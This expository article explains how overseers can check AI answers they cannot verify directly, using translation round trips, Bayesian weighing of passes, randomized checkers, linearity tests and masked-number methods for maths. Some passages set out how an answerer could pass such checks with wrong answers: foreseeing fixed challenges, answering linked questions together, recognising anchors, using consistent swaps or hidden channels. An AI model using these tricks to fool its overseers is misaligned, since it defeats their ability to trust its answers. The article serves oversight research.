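# Backward and round-trip checks on AI answers that people cannot verify directly

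## Checking an answer indirectly: the basic idea

A consistency check tests whether an AI system's answer fits with the input it came from, the system's answers to other questions, or the answer's own derivation. An overseer, the person or system that must decide whether to accept the answer, can run such a check without knowing the right answer. This makes consistency checks attractive when the answer is in a form the overseer cannot judge by looking at it.

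Suppose a supplier who reads no Finnish wants to send a contract to a buyer in Finland. A language model translates the contract from English. The supplier pastes the Finnish text into a fresh session, asks for an English translation, and compares it with the original. If "the buyer must insure the goods" in clause 7 comes back as "the buyer should insure the goods", at least one of the two translations is wrong. If every clause comes back intact, the supplier will probably sign.

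The translation into Finnish is the forward step, which produces the answer from the input. The translation back into English is the backward step, which tries to recover the input from the answer. Together they make a round trip, which is scored by how closely the recovered text matches the original. A round trip lets the overseer compare material they understand. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that translates 100 English sentences into 29 languages and back, uses round trips because recent models compare English with English reliably but are much worse at judging text in languages with little training data. However, the supplier learns only that two English texts match and has to infer from this that the Finnish text is right, so the check is only as reliable as that inference.

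Direct verification needs no such inference, because it establishes that an answer is right by inspecting it, running it, or comparing it with a known answer. A recent example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released it on November 20, 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The proof was made with Claude, and Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that it came with no human-readable paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. The formal statement had to be the Riemann hypothesis rather than something easier to prove, the code had to compile, the theorem it proved had to match that statement, and the proof had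 to be valid, which several independently written checkers confirmed. Human judgement entered mainly at the formal statement, which specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted, and nobody needed to understand the rest of the 17 million lines.

Simpler forms of direct verification work the same way. A programmer runs code against test cases with good coverage, and a teacher checks a sum against the answer key. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that someone prepares answer keys and test cases in advance to make later checking quick. Nobody has prepared anything similar for the supplier's contract.

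### Four families of check

Rebuilding the input means going from the answer back to the question, or at least to its conditions. In mathematics, this often means substituting the answer into the problem. *BiVerify* (2026) does this after a model has written a full solution. A software agent lists the conditions the final answer must satisfy, then the system substitutes the answer, checks equations and permitted ranges, and passes the answer only if every required check holds. *LEDOM* (2025) applies the idea more literally. LEDOM is a language model that runs from right to left and scores a response by the probability it assigns to the original question given that response. The reasoning is that a derivation with invented steps should make the question harder to reconstruct.

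The contract example involves translating into another language and back. The same procedure applies to other pairs of forms, such as programs and plain-English descriptions, where a program is turned into a description and then back into a program.

Another indirect check compares answers to related questions, with no backward step. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the general method, which is to choose questions related in a way that guarantees a particular relation between their true answers, then check whether the model's answers have that relation. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it has to give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, since no team can win without doing so. A person who knows nothing about football can apply this rule. The supplier could do something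 similar by asking, in separate sessions, which costs the Finnish contract obliges the buyer to pay and which it obliges the supplier to pay, then looking for a cost that appears on both lists or on neither.

The last family of checks is questioning a derivation, in which the overseer asks the system how it arrived at the answer. For example, the overseer might ask why it used a particular verb in clause 7, or what the Finnish would have been if the English had read "should". The overseer then looks for replies that are inconsistent with the answer or with one another. However, a fluent system might also give a coherent account of a wrong answer.

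### When going backward is easier, and when it is not

Some answers are much easier to check by working backward than to find. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number that divides RSA-260, a 260-digit product of two secret primes from an old code-breaking challenge. Factoring the slightly smaller RSA-250 in 2020 took months and tens of thousands of computers. Confirming Lu's number takes one division, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*.

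Calculus has the same lopsidedness. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, mention that a complete description of the Risch algorithm, a general procedure for finding integrals, runs to more than 100 pages, while differentiation is always possible and very fast. Suppose a model offers

−x³ cos x + 3x² sin x + 6x cos x − 6 sin x

as the integral of x³ sin x. Finding that by hand is a chore. Differentiating it gives seven terms, six of which cancel in pairs, and what remains is x³ sin x. No wrong answer survives this test or the division test, provided the overseer does the arithmetic correctly, so here a backward check is as good as direct verification. For certain other problems, too, mathematicians can prove that a pass is reliable.

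Many problems are not easier to check than to solve. Wei's essay gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum takes about as much work as computing it. It also gives examples of answers that are harder to check than to produce. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

A more basic obstacle is that many inputs can share one output. If the answer to a word problem is a bill of 48 dollars, the question might have been about six boxes at 8 dollars or twelve at 4. The number alone isn't enough to recover the question, so the backward step has to guess, which can cause two kinds of error. First, a right answer can fail because the guess differs from the original. Finnish uses "hän" for both "he" and "she", so a flawless translation of "she must give notice" may come back as "he must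 give notice". Second, a wrong answer can pass because the backward step fills in common wording that happens to match the original. If an insurance clause says "must" but the Finnish translation wrongly says "should", a translator that has seen "must" in that clause in thousands of contracts may well write "must" anyway.

A backward check can also lose information, so that several answers lead to the same input. Both x² + 5 and x² + 7 have the derivative 2x, so differentiating confirms that each is an integral of 2x. But if the question asked for the integral that equals 5 at x = 0, differentiating can't show which one is right. The conditions that *BiVerify* tests carry a similar risk because they are necessary conditions, which a wrong answer can also meet. If the task is to find the smallest positive number divisible by both 4 and 6, the wrong answer 24 passes both divisibility tests,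 and only a further test for smaller candidates would find 12. BiVerify can include such tests, but someone or something has to think of them.

### How much a pass should raise confidence

Since wrong answers sometimes pass and right ones sometimes fail, an overseer needs a rule for weighing the result. The rule is Bayes' theorem, written in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong)

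The odds are the probability that the answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. The prior odds are the overseer's odds before the check, presumably based on how often this system gets this kind of task right. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often right answers pass than wrong ones. Its denominator is the false pass rate, the share of wrong answers that pass. The false alarm rate is the share of right answers that fail.

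Papers use different names for these quantities. *Forward versus Backward* (2026), which compares ways of training a small Llama model to check its own solutions, reports an "acknowledgement rate", the share of wrong answers that the check flags. This equals one minus the false pass rate. Its "false positive rate" is the false alarm rate. Both numbers are necessary because a check that fails every answer would flag every error but be useless.

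Counting cases makes the formula easier to trust. If 600 of 1,000 translated contracts are right, the prior is 60% and the prior odds are 1.5. If right translations pass 90% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time, 540 right contracts and 120 wrong ones pass. About 82% of those 660 are right. The formula gives the same result: 1.5 × 0.9/0.3 = 4.5, and odds of 4.5 to 1 are about 82%. Of the 340 that fail, 60 are right, so a failure lowers confidence to about 18%.

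If the false pass rate rises to 80% and nothing else changes, the same 540 right contracts pass, along with 320 wrong ones, and a pass raises confidence from 60% to only about 63%. The supplier would see no difference in any single contract that passed, because the English would match equally well in both scenarios.

*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) tested something close to the supplier's situation. English speakers who knew little or no Spanish saw 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance and decided whether each was safe to pass on to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Bilingual annotators had already sorted the translations into ten good and ten bad. With a back-translation in front of them, participants approved 80.5% of the good translations and 37.8% of the bad ones. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, so an approval would raise a 60% prior probability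 that a translation is good to about 76%. But before they received any help, participants across all the study's groups had approved 73.3% of the good translations and 49.1% of the bad, so an unaided approval would already have raised the 60% to about 69%. The back-translation itself therefore added about seven points. The sample is also small, and the 95% interval for the share of bad translations caught runs from roughly 55% to 70%.

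Indirect checks may well reassure people more than they should. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of feedback in experiments on translating from English into Czech and Estonian, reported in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*. Users who saw a back-translation became more confident in the translation they had produced, but the translation was no better.

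The false pass rate also depends on who or what does the backward step, and on the kind of error. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, planted 5,332 errors in translated operator manuals for farm machinery, across 24 languages. A small language model then translated the passages back into English, and Oksanen counted how many errors were still visible. Some were errors the supplier should worry about, in which "must" had been weakened to "should" or "may". Before any further training, 94% of these were visible in the model's English, a false pass rate of 6%. After training on other manuals from the same manufacturer, the model often restored the original obligation, so only 30% were visible, a false pass rate of 70%. Across all error types, the share caught fell from 81% to 65%.

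This result is uncomfortable because the trained model looked better by the usual signs. Its translation-quality scores rose, and alerts on unmodified text dropped from 24.1% to 17.5%. Those alerts can be treated roughly as false alarms, though some of the unmodified translations really did differ from the English. On that basis, a pass from the trained model is about 1.2 times as likely when the obligation is intact as when it has been weakened. A pass therefore raises a 60% prior probability that the obligation is intact to about 64%, which is hardly worth the supplier's time.

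All these estimates depended on someone knowing which answers were wrong, either because bilingual annotators had identified the errors or because researchers had planted them. An overseer without such cases has to guess the false pass rate, which largely determines how strongly a pass suggests that an answer is right.

### Why a failure can settle more than a pass

Correct answers always pass some checks, such as the Argentina rule. If a model gives the team a 50% chance of winning the tournament and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, the two forecasts cannot both be right. In the formula, the probability that a correct pair of answers fails the check is zero, so a single failure reduces the odds that both are right to zero, whatever the prior was.

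A pass does not provide equally strong evidence. P(pass | right) cannot exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio of a pass cannot exceed one divided by the false pass rate. With a false pass rate of 30%, an overseer who is 60% confident in an answer can become at most about 83% confident after a pass, even if the check never rejects a right answer. Getting from 60% to 99% takes a likelihood ratio of 66, which requires a false pass rate of about 1.5% or lower. None of the translation checks above has a rate near that low. As Fluri and colleagues put it, "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs". For example, a model would satisfy the Argentina rule if it gave every World Cup team the same chance of winning and the same higher chance of surviving the group stage, but its forecasts would be worthless.

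A failed check shows that there is an error somewhere, but not where. The Argentina forecasts conflict, but either could be the wrong one. Round trips make this harder, because the error may be entirely in the backward step and the answer may be fine. *M-GATE* lists this as a limitation of its method, since a round-trip score mixes the quality of the translation out with the quality of the translation back. That is why 60 of the 340 contracts that failed the check in the worked example were actually correct. When "should" appears in clause 7, the supplier can't yet tell whether the Finnish is too weak or only the translation back into English is. The sensible next step is to show that one clause to someone who reads Finnish.

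## When passing a check proves the answer right

None of the translation checks had a false pass rate low enough to make an overseer nearly certain of an answer. But for some mathematical problems, the overseer can make the false pass rate as low as they like by repeating the check, and a short proof shows that this holds for every possible wrong answer. Computer scientists developed several such checks between the 1970s and the 1990s, partly to catch faulty software. The proofs also show the exact limits of each guarantee, which helps in judging checks that have no proof.

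### Multiplying by a random vector

Multiplying two n × n matrices (grids of numbers) A and B by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, or a billion if n is 1,000. Suppose a program returns a matrix C, and the overseer wants to know whether AB = C without redoing all that work. Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2024), in *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory*, credit the classic solution to Rūsiņš Freivalds's *Fast Probabilistic Algorithms* (1979). Lecture notes from the University of Washington's *CSE525* describe this method as one of the first published uses of randomness in algorithms.

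The overseer tosses a coin n times to get a random list r of zeros and ones. They multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare that with C times r. If AB = C, the two always match. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes n² multiplications, so with n = 1,000 the trial takes about three million instead of a billion.

For example, suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If r = (1, 1), then Br = (11, 15) and A(Br) = (41, 93), but Cr = (41, 94), so the overseer sees the error. They also see it with r = (0, 1). With r = (1, 0) or (0, 0), the wrong column is multiplied by 0 and the bad answer passes. Two of the four possible lists expose the error, so the false pass rate for one trial is 1/2.

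Any wrong C passes the check with probability at most 1/2. Let D = AB − C, the matrix of errors. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. Once the overseer has tossed every coin except the one for position j, changing that last coin from 0 to 1 changes the result for row i by that nonzero entry, so at most one of the two outcomes can make that result zero and hide the error.

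Twenty independent trials bring this down to 1 in 1,048,576. Since a right answer always passes, the likelihood ratio of a pass is more than a million, and an overseer who was 60% confident in the answer before the check ends up more than 99.9999% confident. The same bound applies whether one entry is wrong or all of them are. An overseer who instead recomputed twenty random entries of a 1,000 × 1,000 answer would find a single wrong entry only about once in 50,000 attempts. The random list does better because it mixes every column into the result, so an error in any column can show up there.

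### Checking a program by questioning it

Freivalds' test uses only the program's answer. Manuel Blum, a computer scientist then at Berkeley, proposed a checker that also runs the program on other inputs. Under the definition in UC Davis' *Lecture 10*, such a checker must approve the output if the program is right on all inputs, and must reject it with very high probability if the program is wrong on the input at hand. The definition doesn't cover a program that is right on this input but wrong on others, and in that case the checker may reject a correct answer.

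The standard example, from *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995), concerns graphs, which are sets of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of one can produce the other. A hexagon is isomorphic to a six-pointed star drawn in one closed loop, because both are rings of six dots. It is not isomorphic to a pair of separate triangles, although both graphs have six dots and six lines and every dot has two neighbours. Nobody can tell by looking whether two graphs with thousands of dots are isomorphic.

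Suppose a program P says that graphs G and H are isomorphic. The checker uses P to build the relabelling:

1. It picks a dot u in G and a dot v in H and attaches the same distinctive cluster of extra dots to each.
2. It asks P whether the altered graphs are isomorphic. If P says no, the checker tries another v. If P says yes, it records that u corresponds to v, leaves the clusters in place and moves on to the next dot in G, using a different cluster.
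3. Once every dot has a partner, it checks that each line in G matches a line in H and that none is left over.

If the last step succeeds, the checker has a relabelling that works, so the "yes" is certainly right. If P rejects every possible partner for some dot, its answers contradict each other, so P has a bug.

A "no" is harder to check because there is no relabelling to show. The checker flips a coin to choose G or H, randomly shuffles the chosen graph's labels, and asks P whether the result is isomorphic to G. If P's original "no" was right and P has no bugs, it answers "yes" exactly when the coin chose G. But if G and H are isomorphic, their shuffled copies look the same, so P cannot tell which graph was chosen and can match the coin only half the time, whatever its bug is. The chance that a false "no" survives twenty of these tests is again below one in a million. The lecture slides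 *Computability and Complexity* use the same coin flip to let a powerful but untrusted prover convince someone that two graphs differ.

The argument holds because the checker has information that P lacks, namely which graph the checker shuffled. The argument does not depend on how P works, so P could be a language model.

### Consistent with what?

Both checks so far settle whether one answer is right. A third, the linearity test of Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld, settles less. It tests a program f that takes a string of n bits and returns one bit. The user wants f to be a particular linear function, meaning one that returns 1 exactly when certain fixed positions in the string contain an odd number of 1s. Each choice of positions gives a different function, so there are 2ⁿ of them.

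Every linear function on bit strings satisfies f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), where strings are added bit by bit with 1 + 1 = 0. A test for linearity picks x and y at random, asks the program for all three values and checks the sum. O'Donnell and Tan (2012) prove in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* that a program that passes with probability at least 1 − ε agrees with some linear function on at least a share 1 − ε of all inputs.

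Their proof takes a few lines. For each set S of positions, let c(S) be the share of inputs on which f agrees with the linear function for S, minus the share on which it disagrees. Then

P(pass) = 1/2 + 1/2 × Σ c(S)³, and Σ c(S)² = 1.

Because the squares of the c(S) add up to 1, their cubes add up to at most the largest c(S). A pass rate of 1 − ε therefore requires some c(S) of at least 1 − 2ε, which means that f agrees with the corresponding linear function on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs. If f resembles no linear function, every c(S) is small and f passes only about half the time.

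Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues found this bound in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*. The original analysis had shown only that the test's rejection rate is at least 2/9 of f's distance from the nearest linear function, meaning the share of inputs on which the two disagree. Suppose every linear function disagrees with f on at least 1% of inputs. To have a 99% chance of detecting that f is not linear, an overseer needs about 2,070 trials under the original bound and about 460 under the sharper one.

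However, the theorem shows only that f is close to some linear function. As O'Donnell and Tan put it, "we do not know which" of the 2ⁿ it is. For example, a program that returns 0 for every input passes every trial, since 0 + 0 = 0. It computes the linear function that depends on no positions. If the user wanted the linear function that depends on every position, this program is wrong on half of all inputs.

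That makes the program a consistent but wrong model in the exact sense. It is one of the functions that satisfy all the test's constraints, but not the one the user wanted. The false pass rate for such a program is 100%, however many trials are run.

Repairing the program's errors doesn't help either. O'Donnell and Tan describe a way to clean up a program f that is close to linear. To find the value at x, the method picks a random y and computes f(y) + f(x + y). If f disagrees with its nearest linear function on a share ε of inputs, this gives that function's value at x with probability at least 1 − 2ε. The method removes scattered errors, but if the nearest linear function is the wrong one, the repaired program gives wrong answers more reliably.

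### Anchors

An anchor, a case whose right answer the overseer knows independently, does help. There are eight linear functions on strings of three bits. Suppose the user wants the one that depends on positions 1 and 3. Knowing that the right answer for 100 is 1 rules out the four functions that don't depend on position 1, including the zero function. Knowing that the answer for 010 is 0 leaves two, and knowing that the answer for 001 is 1 leaves only the right one.

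An anchor helps only if the remaining candidates give different answers for it. The input 000 would have been useless, because every linear function returns 0 for it. The input 110 would also have been useless as a third anchor, because its answer follows from the answers for 100 and 010.

For long strings, the overseer needs fewer than one anchor per position. Any two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a randomly chosen anchor has an even chance of exposing the wrong one. Suppose the linearity test has shown that f is within 1% of some linear function. If that function is the wrong one, f gets a random anchor right with probability at most 51%, and the chance that it gets twenty right is less than two in a million.

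Without the linearity test, twenty right answers would show much less. A program that was wrong on 14% of inputs would still have about a 5% chance of getting all twenty right. A program that passes the test is either wrong about half the time or right nearly everywhere, and a few known answers are enough to tell which. So consistency checks can't identify the right answer alone, but they can make each known answer much stronger evidence. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) gives the linearity test this kind of role in checking mathematical proofs, as a preprocessing step that discards anything not close to linear so that later tests can focus on whether the function is one of the functions of interest.

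### Swapped words and permuted digits

Round trips have the same weakness. A translator that swaps "hot" and "cold" in both directions would pass every round trip. Given "keep the vaccine cold", it would write the Finnish for "keep the vaccine hot". Translating back, it would read the Finnish word for "hot" as "cold" and return the original sentence.

In symbols, let G be a correct forward step, F a correct backward step, and φ any change to the input that can be undone, such as swapping two words. Replace G with "apply φ, then G", and replace F with "apply F, then undo φ". The round trip becomes

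φ⁻¹(F(G(φ(x)))) = φ⁻¹(φ(x)) = x.

The two changes cancel, so the altered pair scores exactly as well as the correct pair. One anchor, such as knowing that "cold" is "kylmä" in Finnish, rules out this swap, but it would not reveal that the translator also confuses "left" and "right". In the linear case, algebra ties all the answers together, so a few anchors can settle them all. Vocabulary has much less of this structure, so each possible swap may need its own anchor.

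Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, work out the formal version for images. CycleGAN, a 2017 method, turns one kind of picture into another, such as one type of medical scan into another, without examples of matching pairs. It trains a network for each direction and tries to minimise the loss, a score that goes up when a round trip fails to return the original picture, and also when the outputs, taken as a collection, do not look like real pictures of the target kind.

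The second requirement rules out some swaps. If texts mention cold milk far more often than hot milk, a translator that swaps "hot" and "cold" will mention hot milk too often. The requirement still allows any φ that leaves the probabilities of all pictures unchanged, such as mirroring when left-facing and right-facing pictures are equally common. Moriakov and colleagues prove that if a pair of networks has zero loss, then altering it by such a φ gives another pair with zero loss. They also prove the converse, that any two zero-loss pairs differ by exactly one such φ. There are thus exactly as many zero-loss pairs as symmetries in the data, and the loss cannot distinguish the correct pair from the others.

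A mathematical symmetry might be too irregular for a network to learn, so Moriakov and colleagues looked for smooth ones. If a generator that can be run in reverse produces the pictures from Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, then every rotation of the noise gives a smooth symmetry of the pictures. They also trained a CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits, where the natural solution is to leave each digit alone. The network instead tended to permute the digits, for example turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s.

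They then tested mirroring on two types of brain scan. For each trained pair of networks, they computed the loss, flipped the outputs left to right and computed it again. They measured how closely the outputs matched the true scans with a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better. The first row of the table shows results from training with the ordinary loss. The other rows show results from training with an added "identity loss", which penalises a network for changing a picture that is already of the target kind.

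| Weight on identity loss | Loss | Loss after flipping | Match to true scan (dB) | Match after flipping (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 23.8 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 2.31 | 24.6 | 15.5 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 4.62 | 24.0 | 15.2 |
| 40 | 3.36 | 11.27 | 24.6 | 16.0 |

With no identity loss, flipping the brain image raises the loss by only about a fifth, so an overseer watching only the loss would barely notice the flip. But the match falls by 8.4 decibels, which means the average squared error is about seven times as large.

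The identity loss partly anchors the translation, because it assumes that a picture already of the target kind should come out unchanged. When this loss has any weight, a flipped output scores several times worse. But excluding this one symmetry hardly improves the match to the true scan. Moriakov and colleagues also show that the added penalty for a symmetry depends on how much it changes the pictures, so the penalty for a subtle change, perhaps a slightly different tumour, could be very small. They advise against using CycleGAN to translate between very different kinds of image in critical tasks such as medical imaging. These networks can also pass a round trip with a bad translation by using a hidden channel (see "What models learn when consistency is the training goal").

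### What a measurement leaves open

With medical scanners, the overseer can say precisely which errors a backward check misses. A scanner takes measurements y, and software has to use them to work out the unknown image x of the inside of the body. The measurements depend on the image through a known rule, y = Ax, so the natural backward check is to apply A to the software's image and see whether the result matches y.

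Suppose an image has two pixels, and an X-ray beam passes through both and measures their total density, so y = Ax = x₁ + x₂. If the true densities are 7 and 3, the scanner reads 10. Software that reports 2 and 8, or 5 and 5, passes the check because those densities also add up to 10. Adding any multiple of (1, −1) to the true image leaves the reading unchanged. These changes form the null space of A. If z is in the null space, then Az = 0, so A(x + z) = Ax = y.

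The guess of 5 and 5 assumes little. Software that has learned from past patients might instead report 8 and 2 because most of them had a dense first pixel. That may well be a better guess, but the reading of 10 is no evidence for it. A second beam that measured x₁ − x₂ = 4 would determine the answer, since only 7 and 3 fit both readings. So would another known fact, such as the density of the first pixel.

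In *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020) studied this on simulated brain scans. MRI scans are quicker if the machine takes fewer measurements, and the simulation kept only a third of them. A neural network trained on 2,500 images of adult brains filled in the missing detail. Bhadra and colleagues compared it with two methods that use no training images, on 69 adult scans and on 69 scans from children with epilepsy, taken on different machines.

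To measure invented detail, they split each image into a part that the measurements determine and a part in the null space. In the regions with the most pronounced null-space errors, they scored how similar each reconstruction was to the true image, with 1 meaning identical. The network's median score on adults was 0.84, against 0.71 and 0.73 for the other methods. On children it fell to 0.75, while the others scored 0.73 and 0.76. In one child's scan, the network drew distinct structures that were in neither the true brain nor the other two reconstructions.

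The simulation was deliberately simple and does not show how often real scanners would produce such errors, but its division of the image does show which errors an overseer can check. An overseer can compute the errors in the measured part without knowing the true image, and software can correct them by forcing its answer to fit the measurements. Computing the errors in the unmeasured part, the null space, requires the true image. The network did well on adults because its guesses about the unmeasured part were good, but its answer could have matched the measurements perfectly even if those guesses had been bad.

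### The conditions behind the guarantees

One condition is that the answerer cannot foresee the challenge. In the small matrix example, a program that knew the overseer would use r = (1, 0) could get the first column right and put anything in the second. A fixed list of fewer than n vectors has the same flaw, because some wrong C passes on all of them. With n well-chosen vectors, no wrong answer passes, but the check then takes as long as multiplying the matrices if it is done by the schoolbook method. Bennett and colleagues call it a longstanding challenge to remove even part of the randomness while staying faster than multiplication. Their methods do this when C has few wrong entries.

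A proof can also guarantee less when the random challenges come from too narrow a range. The linearity theorem assumes that x and y can be any strings. *Low Soundness Linearity Testing on the Half-Slice* (2026) considers challenges limited to strings with equal numbers of 0s and 1s. For a four-question version of the test on these strings, an earlier theorem guaranteed only that a program passing 99% of the time agrees with some linear function on 50.2% of them, when coin-tossing would get 50%. The 2026 paper extends the original three-question test to this setting. An overseer who checks a model only on convenient questions may face a similar gap between how often the model passes and how often it is right, usually with no theorem to bound it.

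The linearity test also needs f to be fixed before the questions arrive. A system that sees x, y and x + y together can make up two answers and add them to get the third. Asking each question in a separate session makes this harder. Interactive proofs with several provers rely on the same precaution, since the provers cannot communicate (see "Questioning a model about its derivation"). The anchors should also be hard to recognise, because a model that recognised them could answer those few cases correctly and return zero everywhere else.

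The overseer must also be able to trust the checking computation. In Freivalds' test they do the arithmetic themselves, and Blum and Kannan's checker compares the final lines itself. But even simple checkers can have bugs. *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?* (Guo, Mukhopadhyay and Cukic, 2004) examined checkers from LEDA, a commercial software library, and found a logical error in one that checked how much flow a network could carry. The supplier with the Finnish contract is in a weaker position than LEDA's users, because a language model does the backward step and its mistakes are much harder to find than a bug in a short program.

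Finally, the constraints and anchors together must allow only one solution. The equation AB = C allows only one C, so Freivalds' test needs no anchors. When there is no proof that the solution is unique, the overseer can look for a change to the answer that every check would miss. In the contract, one such change is to swap "buyer" and "supplier" throughout, both in the translation into Finnish and in the translation back. The English would come back word for word, but the Finnish would put every obligation on the wrong party. A Finnish reader could rule that out by reading one clause that names both parties.

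## Recovering the question from the answer

The supplier could test the Finnish contract with a round trip because the Finnish text contained nearly everything in the English one. The answer to a maths problem contains far less and, like the 48-dollar bill, could belong to many questions. Researchers therefore mask one part of the question and ask a model to recover it from the rest of the question and the answer.

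### Hiding one number

A theatre charges 12 dollars for an adult ticket and 8 dollars for a child ticket. It sells 10 tickets for 96 dollars in total. How many of them are adult tickets? The right answer is 4, because 4 × 12 + 6 × 8 = 96. Suppose one model answers 4, and another, which has mixed up the two kinds of ticket, answers 6. An overseer can check either candidate as follows:

1. Hide one number in the question, such as the adult price, and call it X.
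2. Add the candidate as a fact: "4 of the tickets are adult tickets. What is X?"
3. Give the new question to a model in a fresh session, where it cannot see the original.
4. Compare the model's X with the hidden number. Repeat with other hidden numbers, or several times with the same one, and score the candidate by the share of matches.

If the model does the arithmetic correctly, it gets these results:

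| Hidden number | Recovered from 4 | Recovered from 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult price, 12 | 12 | 10.67 |
| Child price, 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Tickets sold, 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Total, 96 | 96 | 104 |

The wrong candidate fails every time because it can pass only if the model makes a mistake in the backward step. Suppose the model finds a value of X that fits both the candidate and the rest of the question, and this value is 12. Then the candidate fits the original question, so it is right. Freivalds' test has a bound on its false pass rate, but no theorem limits how often a language model will make the kind of mistake that lets a wrong answer through.

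Substituting the answer into the original equation looks similar but asks less of a model. The overseer writes 12a + 8(10 − a) = 96, puts in 4 and gets 96, or puts in 6 and gets 104. Nobody has to solve a new problem, and if the equation is right, simple arithmetic settles the matter. That makes substitution closer to direct verification. (Hiding the 96 in the table amounts to the same calculation, except that a model does it.)

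Substitution depends on someone turning every condition into a test. In the earlier example of the smallest positive number divisible by both 4 and 6, the wrong answer 24 passed both divisibility tests. Masking catches this error. If the overseer hides the 6, the backward question is to find X, given that 24 is the smallest positive number divisible by both 4 and X. Only X = 24 fits, which doesn't match the hidden 6, so the wrong answer fails. Nobody had to think of a separate test for "smallest" because the word stayed in the question.

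### From self-verification to DuPO

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022) describe an early version for language models in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*. A model samples several answers, rewrites each as a statement and uses it to try to recover numbers hidden in the question. Their example asks how many more apples Jackie has than Adam, and the candidate answers are 18 and 2. The model recovers the hidden number, 10, once using 18 and four times using 2, so the system chooses 2.

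On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the backward check raised the accuracy of an OpenAI model of the time from 60.8% to 65.1%. But taking the most common of many sampled answers scored 78.0%, and adding the backward check to that vote raised accuracy to only 78.3%.

*Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (FOBAR, 2023) hides each number in the question in turn and adds the candidate answer with a fixed template, because a model that rewrites the question can introduce mistakes. *RCOT* (2023) has the model rebuild the whole problem, which is possible because the model works from the full written solution and not just the final number. The model then compares the rebuilt problem with the original, looking for conditions that the solution overlooked, invented or misread.

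Researchers mostly use these methods to choose among several answers, which is easier than deciding whether to accept a single one. To choose well, a check only has to score the right answer above the wrong ones. An overseer with only one answer needs to know how often the check passes wrong answers, and that can't be worked out from how accurately it chooses.

She, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *DuPO*, apply masking to much harder problems. They split the input into a known part k and an unknown part u. A backward step T tries to recover u from the answer y and the known part, and the answer's score is proportional to

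exp(−λ · d(u, T(y, k))).

Here d is the distance between the hidden part and the recovered part, and λ sets how quickly the score falls as that distance grows. In maths, d is 0 for an exact match and 1 otherwise.

She and colleagues give the example of a triangle with circumradius 13 (the radius of the circle through its corners) and inradius 6 (the radius of the largest circle that fits inside). The problem adds a condition on the centres of the two circles and asks for the product of two sides. The model's candidate answers were 468, 108 and 312. Under these conditions the product must be 6 × circumradius × inradius, so 468 is right. If the overseer hides the circumradius, working backward from 468 gives 468/36 = 13, while 108 gives 3 and 312 gives about 8.7. In the experiment, the model recovered the hidden numbers in 69.1% of attempts from 468 and never from the other two. Nearly a third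 of the attempts from the right answer therefore failed. When She and colleagues use the method to choose among answers, they run each backward question eight times to get a steadier score.

They tried this on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), using 30 problems each from 2024 and 2025. Choosing the answer with the best backward score raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 68.4% to 77.7%. Nearly all of the gain came from the 2024 problems, where accuracy rose from 70.0% to 86.6%, or about five problems. On the 2025 problems it rose from 66.7% to 68.9%, or less than one problem. An even smaller model went from 20.0% to 53.3% on 2024 but only to 24.1% on 2025. These results are compared with the models' ordinary accuracy, not with a majority vote over the same samples, so some of the improvement may come from sampling many answers, as it did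 for Weng and colleagues. She and colleagues also used the backward score as a training reward, which raised Qwen3-4B's average on four contest benchmarks from 67.9% to 74.4% (see "What models learn when consistency is the training goal").

### Checking the solution in both directions

*BiVerify*, whose backward step uses substitution, adds a forward check of the written solution. A software agent lists the solution's key claims in order and tests whether each one follows from the problem and the claims before it. This can catch a requirement, such as "smallest", that the backward conditions left out. If either check fails, the system revises the solution or repairs the check. It accepts a solution only when the same version passes both checks.

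Combining the backward and forward checks raised average accuracy from 45.6% to 65.7% on 170 contest problems across seven model settings. The backward check alone reached 54.4%, and the forward check alone reached 61.4%. The combined system corrected 261 of the 647 initially wrong answers (40.3%) and made 22 of the 543 initially correct answers wrong (4.1%).

How much the backward check adds depends heavily on the model. For GPT-5.4 mini with extended reasoning switched off, the forward check alone raised accuracy from 22.9% to 70.6%, and adding the backward check brought no further improvement. For DeepSeek's Flash model, also without extended reasoning, each check alone gave about 61% accuracy, and the two together gave 71.2%.

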